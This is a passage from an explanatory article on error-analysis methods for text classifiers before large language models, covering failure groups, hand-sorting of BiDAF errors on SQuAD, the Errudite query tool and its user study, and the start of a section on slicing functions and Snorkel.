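# Error analysis tools for text classifiers before large language models

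## What is a failure group, and how were such groups found by hand?

Error analysis means looking at the examples a machine-learning model got wrong and trying to work out why. A text classifier, a model that assigns one of a few fixed labels to a piece of writing, usually comes with a single score, such as 90% accuracy on a test set. That score doesn't show whether the errors are scattered more or less at random or concentrated in one kind of text, such as sentences that contain a negation. A developer who knows about such a concentration can collect more sentences of that kind, change the model or warn its users.

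Between about 2018 and 2023, researchers built tools for finding these piles, or failure groups. The models were small by today's standards, and each usually did a single job. Most of the work involved three of these jobs.

### The three tasks

Sentiment analysis classifies a text as favourable or unfavourable. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced a common dataset for this task, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, and three human judges rated each of the 215,154 phrases in them. In one sentence, the reviewer complains that a film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or intelligent humor. Nearly all the emotional words in that sentence are positive, so a model that just adds up the words wrongly classifies it as favourable.

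In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing photo captions to paid online workers and asking for one new sentence per label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as entailed, "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neither. When four more people labelled about a tenth of the pairs, all five agreed on only 58% of them, so some of a model's apparent errors on this data reflect disagreement among people.

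The question-answering data of this period mostly followed SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). It contains 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles, and the answer to each is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in a passage from the article. For example, one passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", so the right answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

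Picking an answer span from a passage is a form of classification. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, a model that gives each word in the passage one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. It returns the span whose first-word and last-word probabilities have the highest product. On the SQuAD test set, BiDAF's answer exactly matched a human answer for 68% of questions, which left many errors to study.

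### Slices, and when a slice is a failure group

A slice, which some researchers call a subpopulation, is a subset of a dataset defined by a rule, a shared property or membership in a cluster. In an invented example, a sentiment model labels 1,000 review sentences and gets 100 wrong.

| Slice | Support | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
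| Contains a negation | 80 | 32 | 40% | 32% |
| Longer than 20 words | 500 | 60 | 12% | 60% |
| Contains "however" | 4 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Every sentence the model got wrong | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Support is the number of examples in the slice, or their share of the dataset. Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the slice. A failure group is a slice whose error rate is clearly above the overall rate. The negated sentences qualify because their error rate is four times the average and there are enough of them to make that estimate reliable. Long sentences cover nearly twice as many errors as negated sentences, but they are not a failure group because the model does hardly worse on them than on other sentences.

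The "however" row has a higher error rate than the negations but deserves much less attention. A model with a 10% error rate will get at least two of four randomly chosen sentences wrong about 5% of the time. Someone who checks a hundred words that each appear in four sentences should therefore expect about five of them to have two or more errors by chance.

The group in the last row has perfect numbers but is useless, because nobody can tell whether a new sentence belongs to it without already knowing that the model fails on that sentence. The group lacks coherence. A group is coherent when its members share a property that a person can state and then recognise in new examples. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes such a group as "united by a single human-understandable concept".

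There is no agreed threshold for how far above average a group's error rate must be. Johnson and colleagues require the model's accuracy on the group to be lower than its accuracy on all the data by more than a set amount, for instance 20 percentage points. The negated sentences qualify, with a gap of 30 points. Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, a benchmark for text classifiers, instead count a slice as an error slice if accuracy on it falls below a fixed cut-off. This is simpler, but with a weak model and a high cut-off, most of the dataset can end up in error slices.

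Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, write the condition in terms of loss, a number that measures how wrong the model was on one example:

mean loss inside the slice > mean loss over all the data + ε

where ε is a margin the researcher chooses. For a classifier the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.45 in a two-way choice the model has just got the example wrong, and the loss is 0.8. At 0.01 it was confident and mistaken, and the loss is 4.6. An error rate counts those last two cases the same, while a loss separates them.

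All three definitions require examples the model did not train on. Yu and colleagues point out that a neural network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few mistakes there reveal little about how it will do on other data.

Coherence has no comparable agreed formula. In 2025, Yu and colleagues observed that the field still had no proper measure of it that worked without slices labelled in advance, and they proposed one. Coherence is also not evidence of failure. In a study with 15 participants and an image model, Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many images in a group fitted a participant's description and whether the model did worse on images matching that description. The long sentences in the table are a similar case in text, because they are easy to recognise but the model handles them nearly as well as the rest.

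An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text, and similar texts tend to get similar lists. This lets a program group texts that have no words in common. Which texts count as similar depends on the layer of the network that the embeddings come from. Seo and colleagues looked for the passage words whose embeddings were closest to that of the question word "When". At an early layer they found "when", "After" and "before". One layer later, where the network takes neighbouring words into account, the closest words were mostly years, such as 1945 and 1991.

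### Reading the errors by hand

The ordinary way to find failure groups needed none of this. A researcher drew a random sample of the model's errors, read them, gave each one a cause and reported the percentages. Seo and colleagues did it for BiDAF with 50 wrong answers and six causes:

- Imprecise boundaries (50%): the model answered "1 to 7" where the reference answer was "articles 1 to 7".
- Syntactic complications and ambiguities (28%): asked what people later discovered written by Luther, it gave "A piece of paper" instead of "his last statement".
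- Paraphrase problems (14%).
- A need for outside knowledge (4%): it didn't know that 50 in Roman numerals is L.
- A need to combine several sentences (2%).
- Mistakes in splitting the text into words (2%).

This takes little effort and is often informative. For example, it is useful to know that half of a model's errors are near misses. But in a sample of 50 errors, a group that makes up 4% of errors would appear only about twice, and one that makes up 2% about once.

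Samples of this size were normal. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an error-analysis tool of the same name, surveyed ten papers that had sorted errors by hand. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, with a mean of 85.5, and frequently covered less than 5% of the model's errors. Five of the ten samples had 55 errors or fewer, four had 100 (including the one in Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018), who compared several models on SQuAD), and one, from a paper on toxic comments, had 200. The survey was small and most of the papers were on question answering, but participants in a user study by Wu and colleagues reported samples in the same range. BiDAF got roughly 3,400 of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set wrong, so a sample of 50 covers only about 1.5% of its errors.

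A random sample of 85 errors gives only a rough estimate of how common a cause is, and it can miss rare causes entirely. If a cause lies behind 10% of all errors, its share of the sample will fall within 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 85), or about 6 percentage points, of the true share 95% of the time, so a researcher could report anything from 4% to 16%. If a cause lies behind 1% of all errors, the chance that none of the 85 shows it is 0.99 to the power 85, or about 43%.

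| Errors read | Estimate of a 10% cause is good to within | Chance of missing a 1% cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 points | 61% |
| 85 | 6 points | 43% |
| 200 | 4 points | 13% |

For BiDAF, 1% of the errors would be about 34 questions, enough for anyone reading them together to see a pattern. Halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many errors. The BiDAF sample contained one multi-sentence error, which gives a 95% interval for the true share of such errors from well under 1% to nearly 11%. The ranking of the four smallest causes is therefore mostly noise, but the lead of boundary errors over paraphrase is reliable.

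All of this arithmetic depends on the reader putting each error in the right group, which can't be taken for granted. Seo and colleagues filed the Luther question under syntax, but the question has "discovered" where the passage has "found", so another reader might have called it a paraphrase problem. An error can have several plausible causes, and the reader tends to settle on the most obvious one. The categories also weren't defined strictly enough for someone else to apply, as Wu and colleagues confirmed when they asked other researchers to rebuild some of these groups.

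### The successes that look like failures

A larger sample cannot repair the worst fault of the method, which is that it reads only errors. The quantities in the invented table obey a simple relation:

error rate in a slice = overall error rate × error coverage ÷ support

For the negated sentences, this is 10% × 32% ÷ 8%, or 40%. Reading only the errors gives an estimate of the coverage but not of the support, which also depends on the correct answers. Without the support, a researcher who finds that 60% of the errors are long sentences can't tell whether long sentences are a problem. In the invented case they aren't, since 49% of the sentences the model got right are also long. But a researcher who read only the errors would put length at the top of the list, above negation.

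Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, warned about this and showed how much it could change. They used answers from single and ensemble versions of three SQuAD systems, including BiDAF. A question counted as easy if all six versions answered it exactly correctly (5,874 questions) and as hard if none got even part of the answer (429). They read a sample of mostly hard questions, guessed at the cause, and turned the guess into a feature that a program could compute for every question. They then tested whether the feature separated easy questions from the rest, and kept it if it reached an AUC of at least 0.6 or improved the features they already had. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen easy question scores higher on the feature than a randomly chosen question from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

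The difficulty of a passage barely predicted whether the models would answer a question about it incorrectly. Rondeau and Hazen measured reading difficulty with a standard school-grade formula based on the length of words and sentences, and it got an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Several such measures together got 0.54. All the systems correctly answered a question about a dense passage on prime elements of commutative rings, because the question repeated the passage almost word for word. People find such text hard, so they tend to blame it when they see it next to a wrong answer.

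Simpler features scored higher. The number of question words near the correct answer scored 0.60, and whether the answer was a named entity, such as a date or a person, scored 0.63. Of the questions with named-entity answers, 72% were easy, compared with 44% of the others. From this, Rondeau and Hazen inferred that the systems behaved as if they identified the type of answer required, then chose the candidate of that type with the most question words around it.

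All the accepted features together reached only 0.71, so much of the difference between easy and other questions remained unexplained. Rondeau and Hazen also trained and tested their classifiers on the same questions, which tends to inflate the scores. Reading difficulty scored near chance despite this, so the evidence that it doesn't explain the difference is stronger than the evidence that the accepted features do. They estimated that the work took three to four weeks, mostly spent inventing and testing hypotheses.

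Researchers still sort errors by hand. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) sorts 100 errors, 50 of them from SQuAD, into five categories and attributes 26% to wrong labels in the data. Language models have made it possible to skip the sampling. In *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025), a study of mathematics problems rewritten for different cultures, a language model assigned a type to the errors in a pool of 18,887, and people checked 50 of the assignments. This removes the sampling error in the table above but still leaves out the successes. Even if all 50 checked assignments were correct, the mislabelling rate could still be around 6%.

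### Three degrees of hypothesis

Reading errors suggests what might be wrong with a classifier and is supposed to show how often each problem occurs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) separates these into forming a hypothesis and validating it. The tools of 2018 to 2023 all did the measuring by machine, but they fall into three levels according to how much of the hypothesis a person had to supply before running the program.

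**A person names the group.** The hypothesis is predefined, meaning that someone guesses where the model fails before running the tool. Yang and colleagues give the example of a developer who notices that a toxicity classifier marked a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. The developer writes a short program that collects every comment containing "muslim" or "islam" and measures the error rate across all of them, counting both right and wrong answers. Errudite, slicing functions and the toolkit Robustness Gym work this way. The approach handles Rondeau and Hazen's objection, but the group is only as accurate as the rule that collects it, and the keyword search misses comments that refer to Muslims by mentioning Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Yang and colleagues got around this by having a large language model read each comment and answer yes or no. Their method came after the older tools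 and widens the choice of groups a person can measure, but someone still has to suspect the group first.

**A person supplies attributes and a program searches their combinations.** An attribute is a measurable property of an example, such as its length or a word it contains. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (Gao, Singh and Mooney, 2022) described each question in a commonsense quiz by its words, their parts of speech and broader terms for them from a dictionary database, so that "Texas" also counted as an American state. A program then looked for rules that predicted when the model RoBERTa would be wrong. It found, without anyone having to suspect it in advance, that RoBERTa failed 70% of the time when the correct answer involved an American state. The program's 81 rules covered 60.8% of the errors. Some were narrow. One had an error rate of 100% for answers involving kitchens, but its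 coverage was 1.41%, probably a handful of questions, like "however" in the invented table. The program also can't find a pattern that no supplied attribute expresses. Text proved difficult partly because it doesn't come with attributes, whereas a table of customer records has them as columns.

**In slice discovery, a program groups the examples and a person then names each group.** The program typically uses embeddings and the model's errors, and nobody tells it what to look for. Hua and colleagues show errors from a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical, including "That's the most kind answer that I ever heard" and two close variants. A reader can easily see that these share a faulty superlative. Most groups are harder to interpret, so although the person doesn't have to guess the problem in advance, they still have to guess afterwards what the examples have in common. When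 Johnson and colleagues showed several people the same group of photographs, those people often gave different descriptions of where the model was failing.

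## How did Errudite turn a researcher's suspicion into a measured group?

One SQuAD passage traces the theme music of the television series *Doctor Who*. John Debney made a new arrangement of Ron Grainer's original theme in 1996, and Murray Gold made another when the series returned in 2005. Asked who created the 2005 theme, the model BiDAF answered "John Debney". A researcher might suspect that the model had narrowed the answer to a person and then picked the wrong one, or that it couldn't combine information from several sentences. This error alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

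Wu and colleagues built Errudite, an interactive program, for researchers in this position. They set three requirements for a trustworthy error analysis. The researcher must define a group so precisely that someone else would collect the same examples, for example by writing "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long" (a token is a word or a punctuation mark). The researcher must then apply the definition to the whole dataset, including the examples the model got right. Finally, the researcher must test the suspected cause by changing the text and checking whether the model's answer changes. With Errudite, short queries replaced most of the programming that had taken Rondeau and Hazen weeks, and the program added the test of causes.

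### A query language for examples

The query language consists of targets, attribute extractors and operators. A target is a part of an example. In question answering, the targets are the question (q), the passage or context (c), the correct answer or ground truth (g) and the answer that model m predicted, p(m). A researcher can also pick out smaller pieces, such as `sentence(g)`, the sentence that contains the correct answer.

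An attribute extractor computes a property of a target. These are some values for the *Doctor Who* question:

| Extractor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `length(q)` | Tokens in the question, counting the question mark | 9 |
| `length(g)` | Tokens in the correct answer, "Murray Gold" | 2 |
| `ENT(g)` | Type of named entity in the correct answer | PERSON |
| `overlap(q, sentence(g))` | Share of the question's words that also occur in the sentence with the correct answer | 0.25 |
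| `f1(m)` | Word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical) | 0 |

Other extractors return parts of speech, the dictionary form of a word or the type of question. Operators such as "equals", "greater than" and "and" join extractors into conditions. The condition `length(q) > 20` selects long questions, and `ENT(g) != ""` selects questions whose correct answer is a named entity. After each query, Errudite shows how many examples match and how many of those the model got right. The researcher can save the group, send it to a colleague or run it again on another model.

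A precisely defined group can still be inaccurate. According to its documentation, Errudite gets its linguistic labels from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. If spaCy doesn't recognise "Murray Gold" as a person, Errudite leaves the question out of every group about people without warning, and rerunning the query repeats the omission.

### Do rival answers mislead BiDAF?

In a user study of Errudite, four of the ten experts independently suspected that BiDAF was good at working out what type of entity a question called for but often chose the wrong entity of that type. Wu and colleagues, who call the rival entities distractors, expressed this suspicion as a query. They started from all 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set and added the query's conditions one at a time.

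| Condition added | What it requires | Exact match on the questions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 68% |
| `ENT(g) != ""` | The correct answer is a named entity | 80% |
| `count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g)))` | The passage has more tokens of that entity type than the correct answer has | 79% |
| `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` | The predicted answer has the same entity type as the correct one | 88% |
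| `f1(m) == 0` | The two answers have no word in common | 0% (192 questions) |

The *Doctor Who* question meets every condition. "Murray Gold" is a person. The passage has at least six tokens that belong to people's names (John, Debney, Ron, Grainer, Murray and Gold), and the answer has two. "John Debney" is also a person and shares no word with "Murray Gold".

The final group of 192 questions contains 5.7% of BiDAF's errors, but that share doesn't show that distractors caused them. The last condition admits only wrong answers, so the group has the same flaw as the slice of all misclassified sentences in the invented table. A researcher who read only errors might miss this and report distractors as the cause of about one error in 18. The earlier rows are more informative because they also include questions BiDAF answered correctly.

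BiDAF got 79% of the questions with potential distractors exactly right, compared with 80% of all questions with entity answers and 68% of questions overall. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model isn't particularly worse when distractors are present. The study participants who had believed in the distractor hypothesis rejected or revised it after building similar groups.

Comparing 79% with 80% understates any difference between questions with and without rivals, because the 80% covers all questions with entity answers, including those with rivals. If nine in ten of these questions had rivals, accuracy on the rest would have to be about 89%, ten points higher than on those with rivals. If only half had rivals, the gap would be two points. The condition also counts tokens rather than separate entities, so a passage that named Murray Gold twice and nobody else would meet it despite containing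 no rival.

Rondeau and Hazen had used a different tagger to count the rivals for the same questions. The share of questions that all their systems answered exactly right fell as the number of entities of the answer's type in the passage rose. Among questions with entity answers, the number of such entities separated easy questions from the rest with an AUC of 0.59, which is weak but better than chance. So rivals probably make questions somewhat harder, and Errudite's yes-or-no condition was too coarse to show it.

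Accuracy rose from 79% to 88% at this step, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign that BiDAF is quite accurate once it has matched the question to the right type of entity. But accuracy had to rise. A prediction identical to the correct answer also has the same entity type, barring tagger errors, so the condition removes only wrong predictions.

Suppose there are 100 questions with rivals, of which BiDAF gets 79 right. If those 79 make up 88% of the questions left, about 90 are left, so the condition removed about 10 of the 21 wrong answers. The result could have been anywhere from 79%, if every wrong answer had the right type, to 100%, if none did. At 88%, about half of the wrong answers had the right type, which mildly supports the original suspicion. Some of those would be near misses, such as "June 1945" for "6 June 1945", which the last condition removes.

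A developer could use the group to study BiDAF but not to flag risky questions in advance, because `ENT(g)` refers to the correct answer, which nobody has when a new question arrives.

### Deleting the rival

When a model answers wrongly and the passage contains a rival entity, the rival may not have caused the error. Errudite uses rewrite rules to test whether it did. These rules edit every example in a group in the same way, like search-and-replace, but can also match grammatical labels. For example, `rewrite(q, "who VERB"→"what person VERB")` turns "Who created" into "What person created". Errudite also includes ready-made rules, such as one that deletes all of the passage except the sentence with the correct answer.

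For the 192 distractor errors, Wu and colleagues used the rule `rewrite(c, STRING(p(m))→"#")`. It replaces BiDAF's wrong answer in the passage with a meaningless symbol, so that "John Debney created a new arrangement" becomes "# created a new arrangement". The model then answers the question again. There were three outcomes:

- On 91 questions (48% in the paper's rounding), the new answer was correct.
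- On 56 (29%), BiDAF moved to a different wrong answer, which was almost always another entity of the same type.
- On 45 (23%), it chose the same place in the passage, which now held only "#".

Wu and colleagues concluded that distractors confuse BiDAF in the cases it gets wrong, even though it handles most questions with distractors well. The 48% is hard to interpret without a comparison, though. Deleting a model's first answer gives it a second attempt, and some second attempts will succeed whatever caused the error. To tie the result to entity type, they would have needed to make the same deletion on errors where the predicted answer was of a different type from the correct one, but they didn't report such a test. If about half of those errors also became correct, entity type would not explain the result.

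The 45 unchanged answers may be more revealing. A "#" isn't a person or a date, so BiDAF presumably chose it because of the surrounding words. This fits Rondeau and Hazen's finding that systems favour spans with many question words nearby.

The stakes for BiDAF were small in any case. Another 91 correct answers would raise its exact match by less than one percentage point.

Rewriting can also cast doubt on an explanation that looks obvious. Seo and colleagues had blamed one of their 50 errors on how the text was split into tokens. The question asked what year John Mayow died, and the passage gave his dates as "1641-1679". The software treated the two years as one token, so the model couldn't return "1679" alone. Wu and colleagues wrote a query for cases like this, in which the correct answer's characters appear inside the predicted answer but the two share no token. It found 26 questions,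 or 0.8% of all errors. A rewrite rule that put spaces around hyphens changed 13 of them. BiDAF then got four right, repeated its wrong answer on five and gave a different wrong answer on four. Thirteen cases are few, but the token problem was not the only cause of most of these errors.

Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), who were not on the original team, extended Errudite to relation extraction in *TACRED Revisited*. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two marked names or phrases and decides what relationship, if any, the sentence states between them. When both are organisations, for example, one possible label is that the second is a subsidiary of the first. The researchers tested four models on TACRED, a dataset of about 106,000 sentences.

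Alt and colleagues also suspected that distractors, meaning other entities of the same type as one of the marked pair, caused errors. They grouped every sentence that contained one, and the models' error rates on this group differed little from their overall rates, which ran from 7.9% to 11.9%. Error rates were clearly higher for relations between a person and a place, and for sentences that stated a relation between two entities of the same type. In both groups, the possible labels are easy to confuse. For example, a person's city of residence and country of residence can appear in much the same wording.

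Alt and colleagues tested their rewrites on two models, which gave them a comparison that the BiDAF test lacked. They gave SpanBERT a placeholder in place of each marked name, while they gave KnowBERT the names, which it combined with outside knowledge about them. On sentences that stated a relation between two entities of the same type, both models started with an F1 of about 89, a score out of 100 that balances missed relations against false ones. When Alt and colleagues deleted all the words outside the stretch between the two names, SpanBERT fell to 58 and KnowBERT only to 84. When they deleted the words between the names, both fell to about 48. This is good evidence that KnowBERT relied more on the names themselves and SpanBERT more on the surrounding sentence.

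Alt and colleagues also found wrong labels in the test set, a problem that no query can fix. Before grouping any errors, they asked trained annotators to check the test examples that at least half of 49 earlier models had got wrong. The annotators changed the label on 49.9% of those examples. On the corrected test set, the models' average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1. A query run on the original labels would have counted many correct predictions as errors.

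### Ten experts and one published category

Wu and colleagues tested Errudite with ten people who had built an average of about three question-answering models. Four were graduate students and six worked in industry as researchers or engineers. Each session lasted 90 minutes and began with a tour of the tool.

The participants first tried to reproduce the categories that Seo and colleagues had used for their 50 errors. Wu and colleagues had written queries for two of the categories, and the participants judged how well these matched the published descriptions. They then wrote their own queries for two more and rated those.

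| Category | Who wrote the query | Share of the 50 errors sorted by hand | Share of all BiDAF errors the queries matched | Rated accuracy of the match (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect preprocessing | Wu and colleagues | 2% | 0.8% | 4.3 |
| Paraphrase | Wu and colleagues | 14% | | 3.1 |
| Imprecise boundaries | Participants | 50% | 13.8% to 45.2%, mean 30.9% | 4.8 |
| Multiple sentences | Participants | 2% | Mean 13.5% | 2.8 |

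For boundary errors, the largest group any participant built was more than three times the size of the smallest, even though the category seemed the easiest and the participants were almost certain they had captured it. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two tokens on either side, which matched 22.1% of errors. Another counted inexact answers with a word overlap above 0.7, which matched 13.8%.

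Both definitions include the answer "1 to 7" for "articles 1 to 7", but they differ on other answers. If the correct answer is "gravity" and the model returns "under gravity", the prediction is off by one token and meets the first definition, but its word overlap of 0.67 is too low for the second. A twelve-word answer missing its last three words meets the second definition, with an overlap of 0.86, but fails the first because it is off by three tokens. The two participants also disagreed about answers that share words with the correct one but come from a different place in the passage. One refined the query to exclude them, while the other decided that only the returned text mattered.

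None of the ten reached the 50% that Seo and colleagues had reported. With a random sample of 50 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain an average as low as 30.9%. The original category was probably broader than most participants' versions.

The paraphrase category was even less clear. Seo and colleagues illustrated it with a question about the "first model of education" in Australia, which BiDAF answered with "three-tier" instead of "primary education". Six of the ten participants disagreed with that example. Some thought the category meant that the question and the passage expressed the same thing in different words. Others thought it meant that the model's answer paraphrased the correct one.

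This is strong evidence that a category name, a percentage and one example don't define a group. It is weaker evidence against sorting errors by hand in general, because the participants had no detailed instructions. Alt and colleagues wrote guidelines for nine error categories and had two trained annotators apply them to 1,017 errors. The annotators' agreement was 0.83 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In 646 of the errors the model had wrongly predicted "no relation", which is easy to recognise, and this raised the figure. Without that category, kappa was 0.67, which is still respectable.

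Errudite turned each of the ten participants' interpretations of "boundary error" into a rule that the others could inspect, rerun and dispute. The participants still disagreed, but sorting a sample by hand would have hidden their disagreement behind a shared label.

### What people found without a suspicion

In the second half of the session, the participants explored BiDAF freely while talking through their thinking, and reported an average of 2.1 findings each. Out of 5, they rated the importance of their findings at 3.7, their confidence in them at 4.0 and the ease of finding them, compared with existing methods, at 4.9. There was no control group, so it is unknown how many findings the same experts would have made in the same time with their usual scripts. They had also just spent the session with the tool's creators when they gave the ratings. The ratings show that the experts liked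 Errudite, and five experts commented on how much faster it made exploration, but the ratings don't establish that the findings were correct or important.

Several findings that Wu and colleagues describe, including the distractor hypothesis, began as beliefs the participants already held. Another participant confirmed that BiDAF often failed when a sentence without the correct answer shared many words with the question. That group contained about 18% of the errors, but it is hard to judge how badly BiDAF did there without knowing how many of the group's questions it answered correctly.

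Two participants noticed that BiDAF did much worse on "why" questions than on the other main question types, and each then looked for a reason. One saw that the predicted answers contained the correct answer but were too long, whereas answers to "what" questions were shorter. He wrote a rule that changed "Why" to "What is the reason that" in 151 questions. The answers got shorter in 46 cases and longer in six. Word overlap with the correct answer improved in 19 cases, and in 13 of those the model had shortened its answer to roughly the right words. The appendix gives no count of the answers that got worse, so the net benefit is unclear.

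The other participant found a "why" question that BiDAF had missed although the passage contained the word "because". He collected all the "why" questions with "because" in the passage and found only 40. In most of them, the predicted answer came after "because". Deleting the word made the predictions worse, so the model was using it as a signal. He suggested that more labelled examples of this kind might improve performance. Both participants could start by comparing accuracy across question types, an attribute Errudite already supplied, without a theory about "why" questions.

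Attribute histograms made this kind of comparison easy. Errudite draws a bar for each value of an attribute and colours it by the share of right and wrong predictions, and the bars update when the user selects a group. In the distractor group, the histogram showed, without anyone having to predict it, that people's names and plain numbers were more common than among entity answers in general, and that organisations were less common. The participants rated the histograms 4.3 for usefulness, second only to the query language at 4.8. Rewrite rules and query suggestions both got 3.6.

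The suggestions appear when a user selects some text in an example. Selecting "John" in BiDAF's answer to the *Doctor Who* question brings up queries for predicted answers that begin with a proper noun or a person's name, among others. Errudite ranks the queries about the selected words with this formula:

usefulness = error rate ÷ |support − 50%|

The score divides a group's error rate by the distance of its support from 50%, which penalises groups that are tiny or contain almost everything. For "John", the pattern "proper noun" had an error rate of 27.1% and a support of 35.7%, so its score was 0.271 ÷ 0.143, or 1.90. "Person" scored 0.56 and the literal word "john" 0.40.

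This is a poor way to find failure groups. BiDAF's overall error rate was 32%, so it did better than average on the answers that each of the three patterns described. The formula can also favour a large group with a low error rate over a small group with a high one. A group with 45% support and a 20% error rate would score 4, while one with 5% support and a 90% error rate would score 2. The suggestions mainly helped people write queries by showing them how to generalise from an example they had already found interesting.

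Wu and colleagues used Errudite on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. They compared SAAA with VQACounting, a version of the same model with an added component for counting. VQACounting answered a "how many people" question correctly but did worse than SAAA on one that began "how many brownish". Selecting those three words in Errudite brought up a query for "how many" followed by an adjective. The counting component raised accuracy from 38% to 49% on questions where a noun came next, but by only three percentage points where an adjective did. The noun group was 14 times larger, so the adjective problem mattered less than it appeared from the single example.

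In another case, Wu and colleagues began with the dataset itself. Up to ten people had answered each visual question, and a histogram showed that the model did worse as the number of different human answers rose. Questions with more than five different answers accounted for 29.9% of the errors. They concluded that about 30% of the model's mistakes probably shouldn't count as mistakes, which goes too far, because only some of those errors were unfair to the model. The scoring gave full marks to any answer that at least three people had given. No answer can meet that threshold if ten people give nine or ten different answers, but if they give six, as many as five people may have agreed on one.

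Errudite could reveal a weakness nobody had suspected, but only if someone had already turned the relevant property into an attribute. A user could spot a low bar for "why" questions in a chart because question type was an attribute. The chart would not have had a bar for irony, for example, because irony was not an attribute.

### The cost of writing the rule

Errudite gave less help with exploration to researchers working on tasks such as sentiment or NLI. Its public code repository offers the graphical interface only for question answering and visual question answering, and its developers say they don't expect anyone to extend it. For other tasks, researchers could use the query language in a programming notebook after writing code to load their data and connect their model, but that version had no query suggestions or auto-complete.

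In *iSEA*, a paper about a rival tool, Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022) objected that Errudite's users had to learn a new query language and know enough about the model to form relevant queries. The ten participants do not seem to have struggled with the language after a short tour, but they were experts analysing a well-known model on a well-known dataset. The need for prior knowledge is the more serious objection, and Wu, Errudite's lead author, largely concedes it in the doctoral dissertation *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction* (2022). Wu warns that handwritten filters depend heavily on the user's expertise, are prone to human error, and may produce unrepresentative groups when used to check training data.

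Some suspicions are also hard to express as a rule, even for an expert. Yang, Wu and colleagues tried to collect hotel reviews that discussed location. Searching for the word "location" found 5.9% of them. A longer pattern that added phrases such as "close to" and "neighborhood" found 65%, but only after the researchers had studied 30% of the examples they were trying to find. Errudite's labels for entities and grammar would help with some such groups, but phrases like "near the beach" and "a long walk from everything" have little grammar in common.

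Having a language model read each text closed much of this gap. In the 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues, the best set-up scored 87.9 out of 100 on the location group and averaged 75.9 over 26 groups, on a measure that balances missed examples against wrongly included ones. On real online comments, the average was only 59.2, and the score for comments that mentioned men was 10.9. Those scores come from the models of the time, but there is a more general trade-off. A language model finds more of a group than a written rule, which can miss most of it, but it is harder to see why the model included a given example.

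Wu next worked with colleagues at Apple on Tempura, a 2020 tool that proposes groups automatically. It replaces words in short queries with more general labels, so that "how rich is Bill Gates" also yields the pattern "how rich is" followed by any person. It then selects patterns that represent the dataset and suggests related ones to explore. In a study, eight developers each made about five observations on a dataset or a model's errors. That is more than twice the Errudite average, but the tasks and data differed, and an observation about a dataset may be easier to make than a finding about why a model fails.

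## What could slicing functions mark, and did marking a weak spot help repair it?

Errudite could show a researcher that BiDAF did badly on "why" questions, but the researcher still had to work out how to fix the model. In *Slice-based Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed also using the rule that picks out a group, or slice, of examples to steer the model's training. They called this rule a slicing function. It is a short program that takes an example and returns 1 if it belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. In symbols, it is a function λ: X → {0, 1}, where X is the set of possible inputs.

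Here is one for sentiment and one for NLI:

```
function has_negation(review):
    words = the words of review, in lower case
    if words include "not", "no" or "never": return 1
    otherwise: return 0

function only_hypothesis_negated(premise, hypothesis):
    if has_negation(hypothesis) = 1 and has_negation(premise) = 0: return 1
    otherwise: return 0
```

Both functions look only at the text, so a developer can run them on a sentence nobody has labelled yet, unlike Errudite's distractor query.

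A slicing function can mark anything a program can compute from the input, such as a keyword, a sentence's length or the output of another model. The slice doesn't have to be a group the model gets wrong. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019), which describes Apple's system for maintaining machine-learning products, gives the example of a feature that accounts for 0.1% of queries but appears in an advertisement. Engineers would want to watch that slice even if the model handled it well.

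### Snorkel's labelling functions

Slicing functions grew out of Snorkel, a Stanford system for producing training labels without labelling examples by hand. *Data Programming* (2016) introduced labelling functions, programs that each label part of a dataset and may be wrong or contradict one another. Ratner, Bach and colleagues built a full system around them in *Snorkel* (2017). Their running example is deciding whether a sentence from a medical paper states that a chemical causes a disease. One labelling function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word isn't there.

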